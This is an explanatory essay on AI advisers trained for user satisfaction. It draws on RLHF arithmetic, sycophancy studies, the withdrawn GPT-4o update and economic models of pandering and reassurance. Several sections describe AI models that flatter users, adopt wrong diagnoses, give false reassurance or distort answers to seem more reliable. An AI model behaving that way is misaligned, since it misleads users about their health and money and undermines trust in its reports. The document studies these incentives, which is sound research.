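# AI advisers trained for user satisfaction: reassurance versus accuracy

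## What people buy from an adviser, and how an AI adviser learns to please

People go to financial advisers, doctors and career counsellors for help with decisions they cannot easily judge for themselves. They hope to decide better and to worry less. An adviser can relieve the worry without improving the decision, and a client who feels better may keep coming back either way. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now answer the same kinds of question. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports that in about 6% of sampled Claude conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Companies train these assistants partly on how much people like the answers. If people like comfort more than accuracy, that training could push an assistant toward comfort, much as the need to keep clients might push a human adviser.

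### One question, three answers

In early November 2026 American technology shares fell sharply. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Suppose a 63-year-old woman asks an AI assistant during the sell-off whether she should sell everything. She plans to retire in two years, and her savings are in a fund that mixes shares and bonds.

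The assistant could tell her that moving to cash has usually been a mistake. According to Vanguard's *How to navigate market turbulence*, an investor who switches to cash for three months has a 63% chance of doing worse than one who stays in a balanced portfolio, with an average shortfall of 1.9%. Vanguard sells funds and benefits when clients stay invested, so an honest adviser would name the source. Still, the answer is accurate and will probably calm her.

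The assistant could instead point out that she will need the money soon and that a long slump might force her to sell at low prices. It could add the warning from experts in Kang's *AI stock rout* (2026) that crowded trades, borrowed money and high valuations could keep pressure on shares. This answer would also be accurate, but she may lose sleep over it.

Or it could tell her that markets always recover within a few months and she has nothing to worry about. She would probably find this more soothing than Vanguard's percentages, but it is false. The Nasdaq took about fifteen years to regain its March 2000 peak.

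*Reassurance* is advice, or a way of giving it, that lowers the client's worry, whether or not the worry was justified. *False reassurance* lowers worry more than the evidence warrants. The promise of a quick recovery is false reassurance. Citing Vanguard's figures is honest reassurance, as long as the assistant doesn't hide the 37% chance that three months in cash turns out no worse.

### Reassurance is not the same as agreement

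Much of the careful work on reassurance comes from medicine. Holt and Pincus (2016), in *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance*, defined reassurance as any behaviour by a physician that could reduce a concerned patient's worry. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, reviewed consultations about chronic pain and distinguished generic from cognitive reassurance. Generic reassurance, such as "trust me, you will be fine", lowers anxiety at once but often turns out to be incorrect, and it is associated with worse results later, especially in patients who were already distressed. Cognitive reassurance explains the likely course of the condition and the options for managing it, and the evidence for it is much better. These findings are mostly associations, so some of the difference may reflect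 which patients receive which kind of reassurance.

Comforting words do not always reduce anxiety. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* recorded what doctors said in first consultations and then tracked the patients' anxiety. It found that anxiety fell straight after the consultation, but the fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance the doctor had given. A week later, anxiety had tended to rise where the doctor had offered a plan as reassurance. Counting comforting phrases in a transcript therefore measures only attempts at reassurance, and finding out whether they worked requires asking the client.

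Most research on AI advisers measures something else, *sycophancy*, which means moving an answer or its tone further toward what the user already believes or wants than the evidence warrants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier definitions, which range from Ajeya Cotra's description of people who will "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" to a narrower one from Sharma and colleagues, under which a model favours answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Cotra's description would include false reassurance, but the narrower definition would include it only when the user already believed the comforting claim. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes warmth, empathy and genuine agreement unless they compromise independent judgement or prevent a correction the user needed.

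The difference between reassurance and agreement matters most when they require opposite answers. If a healthy man is convinced that he has cancer, an assistant that agrees with him is sycophantic and frightens him, while one that disagrees and explains why his symptoms suggest something else is right and reassures him. People prone to health anxiety reported something similar in interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. They described AI answers as calmer and more proportionate than web searches, and one said the AI "didn't exaggerate the risks". But if a sick man hopes that his lump is nothing, an assistant that agrees with him also gives him false reassurance.

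In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 1,391 written medical cases, and a simulated patient then insisted on a diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. One type of patient was an anxious self-researcher who quoted things found online. Another was a diagnosis avoider who argued for a belief that felt easier to accept. Across all patient types, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. That figure measures only agreement. Simulated patients have no worry to measure, and the figure combines cases where agreeing would alarm a real patient with cases where it would soothe one.

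Experiments with real users can also mix a reassuring tone with agreement in the instructions they give the assistant. One set of instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tells the assistant to sound reassuring and confident and to play down doubt, and a harsher set tells it never to say the user is wrong. If users preferred an assistant under the milder instructions, they could be responding to the confident tone, the support for their views, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) keeps the instructions on tone identical and varies only how the assistant responds to the user's views, so its results can be attributed fairly cleanly to agreement.

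### Why a client can grade the comfort and not the advice

The investor knows within a minute whether she feels better. Whether she got good advice is much harder to find out.

Economists call a service like this a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and the standard survey is Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). In their running example, a car owner knows that a repair fixed the problem, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new engine. Sellers can exploit this by doing too much, doing too little, or charging for work they did not do. Buyers who can judge quality seem to buy differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven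 major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

Erlei (2025) extends the idea to AI in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, arguing that when people rely on a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, the model takes the expert's place and they cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. The fit is only partial, because a mechanic earns more by selling a bigger repair, while a company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when its chatbot recommends surgery. But in both cases the client cannot check the advice, so the client's feelings become the easiest measure of its quality. Some economists in finance go further and treat the feeling as part of the product. In the Money Doctors model, for example, investors pay for a trusted manager who makes risk less frightening.

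Records of panic selling show how long the investor might have to wait to learn whether a decision was right. *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) studied 298,556 American households with brokerage accounts between 2003 and 2015. It defined a panic sale as a fall of at least 90% in a household's equity holdings within a month, with at least half of the fall due to trades. About 9% of households made at least one. Selling hurt when the market was already improving and helped when it was deteriorating fast, but nobody knows at the time which is happening. Much of the cost also comes from staying out of the market too long, and 30.9% of the panic sellers had not gone back into risky assets by the end of 2015.

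She would learn little about her adviser even from a clear result. If Vanguard's 63% is right, an adviser who always recommends staying put will look wrong after three months in more than a third of cases. A client would need about ninety separate decisions to distinguish that adviser from one who flips a coin, by the usual statistical standards, and few people live through that many market falls. An AI company with millions of users could in principle collect that many cases in a day, but only if it found out how they turned out.

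### How satisfaction reaches the model

Companies mostly collect *satisfaction signals*, which are users' or raters' immediate judgements of a response, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. They also track *engagement*, which is how much and how often people use the product, including whether they return. Neither measures the *outcome*, which is what happens to the client after acting on the advice.

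A satisfaction signal can enter through training. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge body of writing, and then learns from examples of good answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then adjusts the model to produce responses that people rate highly. In the common version, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, raters compare candidate answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It then scores new answers from the assistant, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

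The reward model usually rests on a formula known as Bradley–Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose raters compare the honest answer built on Vanguard's figures with the promise of a quick recovery, and 60% prefer the promise. Their choice is understandable, since they cannot see next year's prices. The formula then scores the promise about 0.4 higher than the honest answer. Training moves the assistant toward higher-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. In the textbook version, training multiplies the odds of the promise by e raised to the score gap divided by the penalty's weight. If the weight is 0.1 and the assistant was at first equally likely to give either answer, it ends up making the promise about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters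 preferred it.

Those numbers are an illustration, and real training also rewards other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe alongside whether users like them, and says the relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the untuned model's highest-scoring answers, and traces this to a bias in the raters' choices. More raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many raters the same way, so checking whether they agree does not remove the error. The theorems on sycophancy are about agreeing with the user. The same arithmetic would apply to a soothing tone only if raters favour one, which would take an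 experiment to establish.

User satisfaction can also shape an assistant later, when a company chooses which version to release. OpenAI describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users in a live comparison, or A/B test, and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The same thumbs-up ratings can be used for both training and selection, as they were in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days as too sycophantic. Training changes the assistant through many small adjustments, while selection only determines which candidate the public gets. Selection happens less often. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, though its engineers also test smaller changes before combining them. But selection can reflect things no rater sees, such as whether people come back the next day. A company could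 therefore stop training on user ratings and still drift toward pleasing answers by releasing whichever version people used most.

Outcomes don't influence training in a comparable way. Anderson and colleagues point out that they arrive late, need follow-up to observe, and are hard to turn into the frequent feedback that training needs, while usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* gives an invented but believable example of where that can lead. A woman who has finished treatment and shows no sign of disease asks an AI several times a day whether a pain means the cancer is back, rewording the question until the answer comforts her. The answers may be true, but the relief fades and she asks again, which makes her look like an excellent customer on a usage chart.

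### What would count as evidence

The worry about AI advisers involves three claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that rewarding satisfaction lowers accuracy. Researchers can test this by training the same model with and without that reward and comparing the answers. The second is that users rate the more pleasing assistant higher or return to it more often, and testing this requires randomly assigning people to different assistants. The third is that users end up worse off, and testing this requires following them after the conversation ends.

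Evidence for one claim does not show whether the others are true. Users might love a sycophantic assistant but ignore its advice. False reassurance can also do some good. If the 63-year-old believes the promise of a quick recovery and stays invested, and the market happens to recover, she ends up richer than if a careful account of the risks had scared her into selling. She will probably also trust the assistant more next time.

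## Economic models of why reassurance sells

Professionally managed mutual funds have long done worse than the market. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites studies that put the average American fund about two-thirds of a percentage point a year behind the market after fees. Some studies find a gap of 2 points once investors have also paid the brokers and advisers who picked the funds. These clients would have been richer with a cheap index fund, which holds the whole market. The paper suggests that they stay because performance is only part of what they buy. In its model, many people are too nervous to hold shares on their own and will pay someone they trust to make the risk bearable.

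### Paying for calm

Trust in this model comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and what the economists call "schmoozing", and has little to do with results. It makes a given investment feel less risky, and isn't mainly about theft, which few American fund investors fear. The model is therefore about reassurance and, in its basic form, doesn't involve agreement.

A client divides her savings between cash and a risky fund. The fund is expected to return R more than cash, with variance σ, and the manager charges a fee f on each dollar in it. If she puts a share x of her savings in the fund, her benefit compared with holding only cash is

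U = x(R − f) − (a/2)·x²·σ.

The first term is the extra money she expects after fees. The second is her discomfort with the uncertainty, scaled by the anxiety weight a, which trust lowers. Her best choice is x = (R − f)/(aσ), which gives her a benefit of (R − f)²/(2aσ). A lower anxiety weight therefore makes her invest more and feel better off, though the fund hasn't changed.

Suppose she has $100,000, the fund is expected to beat cash by 6% a year, and the variance is 0.04, which means that a typical yearly swing is 20%. Her anxiety weight is 10 alone and 3 with an adviser she trusts. (In the original model people investing alone are infinitely anxious and hold only cash, but Gennaioli and colleagues note that their results need only that people take more risk with a manager.)

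| Situation | Amount in the fund | Expected yearly gain over cash, after fees | Typical yearly swing | Benefit as she feels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, anxiety weight 10 | $15,000 | $900 | $3,000 | $450 |
| Trusted adviser, 1.5% fee | $37,500 | $1,688 | $7,500 | $844 |
| Trusted adviser, 2.7% fee | $27,400 | $900 | $5,500 | $450 |
| Alone but calm, anxiety weight 3 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 |

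At a fee of 1.5%, she gains from hiring the adviser, even though every dollar she invests trails the market by 1.5%. At about 2.7%, she is indifferent between hiring the adviser and investing alone. She expects to earn $900 either way, but with the adviser her savings fluctuate nearly twice as much, and the only benefit she gets for the fee is feeling calmer.

Competition doesn't push the fee down to cost, because another adviser would make her more anxious. If hers charges 1.5% and a rival offers the same fund for 0.5%, she stays as long as switching would raise her anxiety weight from 3 to about 4.5 or more. With two competing managers, the fee settles at

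f = (θ/(1 + θ)) · R/2,

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much clients differ in trusting one manager over the other. If everyone trusts both equally, θ is 0 and so is the fee. At the other extreme the fee is a quarter of the excess return, which in the example is 1.5%. General nervousness doesn't appear in the formula at all. A manager can charge for the extra worry that leaving would cause, but not for worry that any manager would relieve. The formula also implies higher fees on riskier funds, because they have higher expected returns, and this fits the evidence on fees that Gennaioli and colleagues review.

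### When the calm is worth paying for

The client in the example moves $22,500 from cash into an investment that pays more on average, and she expects to end the year $788 richer than she would on her own. By the model's measure, investors are always better off when managers are available than when nobody can hire one.

That measure takes her feelings at face value. It counts her as facing less risk because she feels less, and Gennaioli and colleagues acknowledge that trust may be "at least in part illusory". They argue that clients may benefit even then, by reaching higher returns with less anxiety, but they leave a full treatment aside. (Shleifer and Vishny co-founded an asset-management firm, in which Vishny kept a stake.)

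In this example, whether the adviser helps her depends on which anxiety weight reflects her real interests. If 3 is right and her fear when investing alone was exaggerated, the adviser has corrected a mistake. But the benefit from hiring is then only $79, because her cautious portfolio was better than it felt. Any fee above about 1.7% makes her worse off, though she would willingly pay up to 2.7%. If 10 is right, perhaps because she retires in two years and couldn't recover from a large loss, the adviser has talked her into so much risk that she would be better off holding only cash. This would be false reassurance even if the adviser never said anything untrue.

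A client who was already calm gains nothing either, because she would have put $50,000 in the fund by herself and paid no fee. So the model's case for paid reassurance applies to people who avoid shares out of fear, and its strength depends on how many of an adviser's clients do so.

Reduced anxiety is also hard to distinguish from greater optimism. Gennaioli and colleagues show that their model is formally equivalent to one in which a trusted manager makes clients expect higher returns, so both versions predict the same portfolios. A client's trading records could therefore show that she took more risk after meeting an adviser, but not whether she was less worried or more optimistic.

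### Why advisers go along with mistakes

So far the client has been right about what the fund will earn. An adviser is *pandering* when he deliberately endorses a client's mistaken belief to win business.

Gennaioli and colleagues add a second fund and let clients misjudge the returns on both. Investors often expect whatever has gone up recently to keep going up, so suppose the client believes that a technology fund will beat cash by 9% and a fund of duller companies will beat it by 3%. The correct figures are 5% and 7%, which the manager knows and could tell her.

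In the model, managers charge a fixed fraction of the return that clients expect. Clients who expect a higher return also invest more, so the manager's profit rises with the square of the expected return. If the two funds are equally risky, the manager earns 9² + 3² = 90, in arbitrary units, from the client's mistaken expectations of 9% and 3%, but would earn only 5² + 7² = 74 if she correctly expected 5% and 7%. Both pairs average 6%, so she isn't too optimistic overall, but correcting her would still cost the manager 18% of the profit. The manager therefore lets her put more money into the hot fund and charges her more for it.

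The same formula predicts that a manager will disagree with a client who is too pessimistic. If she thinks shares will barely beat cash and wants to sell everything, a manager whose fee depends on the amount invested earns more by talking her out of it. Such a manager would reassure clients both by agreeing with them in a boom and by arguing with them in a crash. Evidence that advisers contradict frightened clients therefore doesn't show that they would contradict excited ones.

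Concern for reputation might discourage managers from pandering, because clients who buy an overpriced fund are eventually disappointed and may blame the manager's skill. Gennaioli and colleagues model this with two rounds of investing, in which managers differ in ability and clients judge them by their returns. When clients trust both managers equally, there is no equilibrium in which both pander. Competition has already pushed first-round profits to zero, so a manager who buys the unpopular fund loses no profit and gains a better reputation.

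Trust changes that, because managers now have profits to lose. In the extreme case where clients never leave, both managers pander if they care little enough about the future, or if returns reveal little enough about skill. The second condition is common in advice, where a client might need to see dozens of decisions to tell a good adviser from a lucky one. The cases between no loyalty and total loyalty were too complicated to solve in general, but a simplified version gives similar conditions. The model also assumes that clients learn nothing from seeing which fund the manager picked. Gennaioli and colleagues give the real example of managers who specialised in cheap, unfashionable shares but moved into technology stocks during the internet bubble.

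The squared returns don't apply to an AI company that charges a flat subscription, because it doesn't collect a percentage of anyone's savings. The point about loyalty might still apply. If users stay because an assistant is familiar and pleasant, and can't tell whether its advice worked, the company loses little business when the advice is bad.

### When worry itself matters

In *Money Doctors*, anxiety matters because it changes how people invest. Other economists treat worry as a harm in itself, which people may try to avoid even when doing so harms their health or loses them money. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) starts from patients who turn down free information. In two studies, 40% of high-risk people declined a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer, and 57% declined to learn the result of one for a type of colon cancer. Other research found that women whose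 breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing.

In Kőszegi's model, a patient's wellbeing today depends on how healthy she expects to be in the future. A diagnosis lets her choose the right treatment, but it might bring bad news. She avoids the doctor when her dread of bad news outweighs the benefit of better treatment, which can happen only if bad news hurts her more than equally good news pleases her.

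Suppose a woman finds a lump. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless and her future health will be 100 on some scale, and a 10% chance that it is cancer, in which case her health will be 40 with treatment and 20 without. If she doesn't see a doctor, her expected health is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If she does, it is 94, so a patient who cared only about her health would go. But suppose losing a point below 80 feels three times as bad as losing a point above it. Learning that she has cancer would then feel like −40, and going to the doctor would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−40) = 86. Since this is less than 92, she stays at home.

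She would have a rash checked if it could lower her health to 85 at worst, because that would still be above the range where losses hurt so much. Kőszegi proves more generally that fear keeps people from getting checked only when the news could be serious. The usual cost-benefit analysis would suggest the opposite.

His second, less expected result is that, under certain conditions on the patient's fear and the value of information, a frightened patient sees either the best doctor available or none. She never picks a worse doctor in order to learn less, because anyone willing to hear most of the news also wants to hear the rest. This counts against the idea that worried people will seek out vague or soothing advisers. But the doctors in this model only pass on what they know, so patients can't choose one who distorts the truth. The model also assumes that patients interpret everything they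 hear correctly.

### Can false reassurance be kind?

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policymaker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect her wellbeing. Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency*, extends their approach to a doctor who also guides a decision. The doctor wants exactly what the patient wants, which is both good health and good feelings about the future.

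Suppose a doctor knows a cancer patient's prognosis and can convey it only by recommending a treatment. The prognosis is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Aggressive treatment is right above 0.5, and palliative care, which aims at comfort, is right below it. The harm from choosing wrongly equals the distance between the prognosis and 0.5. At 0.48, the two treatments are almost equally good medically, but "fight it" sounds much more hopeful, so a kind doctor recommends aggressive treatment. The same reasoning applies at 0.45 and continues to apply until the medical harm outweighs the hope. If feelings make up 30% of the patient's wellbeing, the doctor recommends aggressive treatment to everyone above about 0.3.

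Patients who understand this gain nothing from the kindness. They know that "fight it" now covers some poor prognoses, so the hope it gives them falls from 0.75 to about 0.62. A recommendation of palliative care now implies a worse prognosis than before, so the hope it gives falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Average health drops from 0.50 to 0.48, and average hope drops with it, because patients who interpret the advice correctly can't, on average, expect better health than they get. Kőszegi finds that the more patients care about their feelings, the worse they do.

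Naive patients take each recommendation at face value. Their average hope rises to about 0.61, while their average health falls to about 0.48. With feelings weighted at 30%, their combined score is roughly 0.52, slightly better than the 0.50 they would get from an honest doctor. So false reassurance can benefit patients overall in this model, but only if they don't recognise it, and their health is still worse. The result also depends on there being a single conversation, whereas real patients have years to notice that things didn't turn out as well as the doctor suggested.

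Kőszegi identifies some situations in which the problem shrinks. If the wrong choice is very costly, the doctor gives nearly honest advice. If every possible condition is equally treatable, no recommendation carries bad news, so the doctor has no reason to distort the advice. Professional guidelines can also help sophisticated patients by committing doctors to recommendations in advance.

When a doctor can show the patient a test result and the patient knows the doctor has it, the doctor also reveals everything, because the patient would take silence as bad news. Kőszegi credits the original version of this finding to Caplin and Leahy. But if the doctor might plausibly not know, the doctor can hide moderately bad news and is blunt only when the patient would otherwise make a serious mistake. A chatbot's user is usually in a similar position to this second patient. If the assistant doesn't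 mention cancer, she can't tell whether it ruled cancer out, never considered it, or left it out to avoid upsetting her.

### Why an AI company might want agreement that nobody rewards

The usual explanation for sycophancy in AI is that raters and users reward it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company could benefit from sycophancy even if nobody rewarded agreement. Their model covers only agreement, not reassurance, because its users have beliefs but no worries.

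In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises how well its AI performs on, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user asks about something else and can't tell whether the AI is less reliable there. The company wants her to keep believing that the AI is as good on her question as advertised. Before any questions arrive, the company chooses a rule that turns the AI's actual estimate into the answer users see. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this resembles training, where a company can't consider each question separately but can shape how its AI answers.

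Suppose the 63-year-old investor thinks she needs $500,000 to retire, and the evidence the AI finds points to $600,000. A sensible adviser weights the two figures by how good the evidence is. An AI as reliable as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 0.97 and answer $597,000. A weaker AI should give its evidence less weight, and at 0.3 its honest estimate is $530,000. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to $500,000 than the AI's honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away.

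She then decides whether to check the answer, and a check reveals the truth. Cheng and Reshidi show that the company's best rule minimises a loss with three parts:

Loss = D(Q, P) + D₀·E[α] + (1/2v)·E[α·(answer − honest estimate)²].

In the first part, Q is the spread of the AI's answers, P is the spread that an AI of the advertised quality would produce, and D measures how much they differ. A reliable AI's answers often differ greatly from what users expected, so an AI whose answers never do is evidently less reliable than advertised. The second part is the probability of a check, α, averaged over answers and multiplied by D₀, the average damage that a check does even when the weaker AI's answer is honest. A check does this damage because the weaker AI's answers tend to be further from the truth. The third part is the additional damage when a check catches an answer that the company has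 distorted, and v is the uncertainty that would remain with an AI of the advertised quality.

Honest answers never minimise this loss, no matter how users check. Moving every answer very slightly away from the honest estimate barely raises the penalty, which depends on the square of the distance, but immediately brings the benefit of resembling the better AI.

If users check all answers at the same rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate (Theorem 1). The company then can't affect the second part of the loss, so it only has to weigh looking bold against getting caught. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. With no checks, the weaker AI in the example would inflate its $530,000 to about $554,000. It would say about $536,000 if users checked a quarter of all answers, and about $532,000 if they checked every one.

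Theorem 2 covers users who check surprising answers more often. They check answers close to $500,000 less, so those answers are less likely to expose the weaker AI. If checking rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. Cheng and Reshidi compute a case with the same weights of 0.97 and 0.3, in which users almost never check answers they expected and check about a quarter of very surprising ones. The AI then moves about 85% of its estimates toward the user's view and exaggerates the rest. A third theorem shows that the sycophantic range grows as the company advertises higher reliability.

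Whether this also reassures the investor depends on what she feared. If she needs more than she thought, a sycophantic answer understates the amount and gives her false comfort. If the evidence had pointed to only $400,000, a sycophantic answer would have kept her worrying about money she didn't need.

The model makes some strong assumptions. One is that a check reveals the exact truth, and in the computed case about half of all checks on honest answers would cut the odds that the AI is as good as advertised by a factor of 30 or more. Real users consult another website or a relative and remain unsure. Cheng and Reshidi argue that noisier checks would weaken the incentive but not remove it. They also take the pattern of checking as given, although they find conditions that make it rational, such as when the user is held responsible only for mistakes that made her change course.

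The theory's predictions differ from those of the usual explanation. If raters' preference for agreement were the only cause, removing it from training should eliminate sycophancy, but in this model the incentive remains. Sycophancy should also vary by topic, fading where the AI is nearly as good as advertised and where it knows almost nothing. In the second case, nearly all its honest estimates would be close to the user's view, and it would have to move them further away to look competent.

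### Older models of yes-men

Economists had explained conformity in other ways before. In Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men", bosses judge workers subjectively, comparing the workers' reports with their own opinions. This gives workers a reason to report the boss's opinion back. Cheng and Reshidi regard this as close to their idea, but Prendergast's workers earn good evaluations by matching the boss's opinion. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, users don't directly reward an answer for matching their view, but they check it less.

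Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model of media bias gives a reason why agreement with a user's beliefs might be real evidence of a source's quality. Suppose a user is 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The user would expect a perfect source to say "no" 20% of the time. A source that is right only 70% of the time would say "no" in 38% of cases, because it often says "no" when the answer is "yes". A "no" is therefore more likely to come from the worse source, and a weak source can look better by saying "yes" more often.

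The logic reverses when the answer is an estimate instead of a yes or no, because a better source's estimates stray further from what the user expected. The same incentive to look competent could therefore make an AI sycophantic about whether to see a doctor and overconfident about how much to save. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, conclude more generally that experts who want to seem well informed typically don't report truthfully. How they depart from the truth depends on the kind of information they have, so a concern for reputation is not enough to predict flattery.

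### Users who see it coming

The harm a slanted answer does depends partly on whether the user expects the slant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a small model to explain an experiment in which sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Like Cheng and Reshidi's model, it deals with agreement rather than worry.

Suppose one person expects shares to rise 10% next year and another expects them to fall 10%. The AI estimates the change from its evidence, then adds a slant, β, in the direction each person already leans. If its evidence suggests no change and β is 4 percentage points, it tells the optimist to expect a 4% rise and the pessimist to expect a 4% fall.

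People who expect a slant of 4 points subtract it. Both conclude that the evidence points to zero, and if they give the AI's evidence the same weight as their own view, they end up at +5% and −5%. The gap between them has halved, exactly as it would have with an honest AI. In general the gap changes by

w·[2(β − β̂) − G],

where G is the original gap, w is the weight people give the AI's evidence, and β̂ is the slant they expect. Only unexpected slant matters. Naive users who expect none take the +4% and −4% literally and end up at +7% and −7%. They are still closer together than before. For the AI to drive them apart, the unexpected slant would have to exceed half the original gap, which here is 10 points.

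Uncertainty about the slant harms even sophisticated users. If they know the average slant but not how slanted a particular answer is, they sensibly give the AI less weight and so make less use of some good evidence. An assistant with a steady, well-known bias would do less damage than an erratic one.

This result is more optimistic than Kőszegi's, in which patients who understood their doctor's slant still lost out. The results differ because users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model receive a number and can subtract the slant from it, whereas patients in Kőszegi's model hear only "fight it". The doctor says this for any prognosis from 0.3 to 1, so knowing the doctor's habits doesn't tell patients where in that range they fall. Advice about health and careers is often a recommendation like that, and users may find its slant harder to correct for than the slant in a forecast.

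### What the evidence has to settle

All of these results follow from assumptions about how clients and advisers behave, and several of those assumptions can be tested:

- Clients take more risk with an adviser they trust, and they stay after poor results. If they leave as soon as returns disappoint, there is little profit in reassurance alone.
- Advisers endorse beliefs that bring in business and correct those that don't, so what they say should depend on which way the client is wrong.
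- Soothing advice really does lower worry, and clients reward the adviser for it. Kőszegi's doctor comforts patients out of kindness, but comfort can shape an AI through training only if it affects ratings or use.
- Users check surprising answers more than expected ones. If they check at random, or hardly at all, Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts exaggeration.
- Users know roughly how slanted their assistant is. Newcomers may not, and even experienced users could be caught out when a company updates its model.

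## Client records and field tests of financial advisers

One of these assumptions is that clients take more risk with an adviser they trust. Economists can test it in a laboratory by varying how trustworthy a manager looks while keeping the investment the same. They need records of real accounts to find out what clients get for that trust and whether they stay when results are poor. Researchers have done both kinds of study but have rarely measured worry, so most conclusions about reassurance are inferences from what people did with their money.

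### A laboratory test of trust

In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Germann, Loos and Weber (2018) had 114 people in Mannheim, nearly all of them students, play a trust game. One player receives 100 tokens and can send some to a partner. The experimenters triple the tokens sent, and the partner then decides how many to give back. A partner who gives back a lot shows some trustworthiness, because they could have kept the tokens.

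Each participant then became an investor and saw two "money managers", who were two other participants. The investor knew only what each manager charged and how much each would have given back in the game. Both managers offered the same risky fund, and the screen showed its expected return of 6% and typical swing of 20%. The more generous manager charged 1.5% and the other 0.75%. The managers made no decisions and received none of the fees, so an investor who cared only about money had every reason to invest more through the cheaper one.

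On average, the investors put 46% of their tokens into the fund with the more trustworthy manager and 29% into the fund with the cheaper one. They had not overlooked the fees. When two managers were equally generous, investors put 33% in with the cheaper one and 26% with the more expensive one. In the *Money Doctors* formula of Gennaioli and colleagues, where trust lowers a client's anxiety weight, the averages for managers who differed in generosity correspond to a weight of about 4.5 with the less trusted manager and 2.4 with the more trusted one. The extra risk investors took with the more trusted manager raised their expected gain from 1.5% of their tokens to 2.1%. The same risk with the cheaper manager would have raised it to 2.4%.

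In a separate task, investors said they would accept a fee of 1.95%, on average, from a more trustworthy manager when the other manager charged 0.75%. This is weaker evidence because the answers didn't affect anyone's pay.

Because other explanations don't seem to account for the whole effect, Germann and colleagues infer that trust made people less averse to risk. They didn't ask participants how anxious they felt. After the experiment, 66 of the 114 participants said they had expected trustworthy managers to perform better, although the screen showed that the funds were identical. Among the 36 who hadn't expected this, the gap between the two managers was still 14 percentage points. But half of all participants said they had wanted to reward the generous manager. Among the 36 who denied this motive, the gap was only 9 points and could have been due to chance.

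*Trust and delegated investing*, the published version by Germann, Mertes and colleagues (2025), deals with this objection better. According to *Trust vs fees*, an article in UNSW BusinessThink, which is published by one co-author's university, the paper adds two experiments. One showed the original trust-game results to new participants, who had much less reason to repay a kindness, and the other used photographs to vary how trustworthy the managers seemed. The effect persisted, so gratitude probably doesn't explain all of it.

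Greater optimism could still explain some of the effect, because a calmer investor and a more optimistic one choose the same portfolio. An investor's 100 tokens were also worth only €5, which is hardly enough to make anyone anxious. The managers never spoke to the investors, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reassuring words or agreement. It did show that people take more risk, and tolerate higher fees, when they have a reason to trust the manager.

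### What clients get for their fees

Bergstresser, Chalmers and Tufano (2009), in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of Brokers in the Mutual Fund Industry*, compared funds that Americans bought through brokers with funds they bought directly between 1996 and 2004. Except for foreign share funds, the broker-sold funds had lower returns for the risk they took, even before subtracting the cost of selling them. Brokers were also no better than direct buyers at dividing money between broad types of asset.

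Bergstresser and colleagues thought their results could mean that brokers provide benefits that don't appear in fund returns, or that conflicts of interest lead them to recommend worse funds. Germann and colleagues argue that trust is that benefit. Fund returns can't show which explanation is right, because they don't show what the same investor would have done without a broker. Someone who would otherwise have left everything in a savings account may gain even from a mediocre fund.

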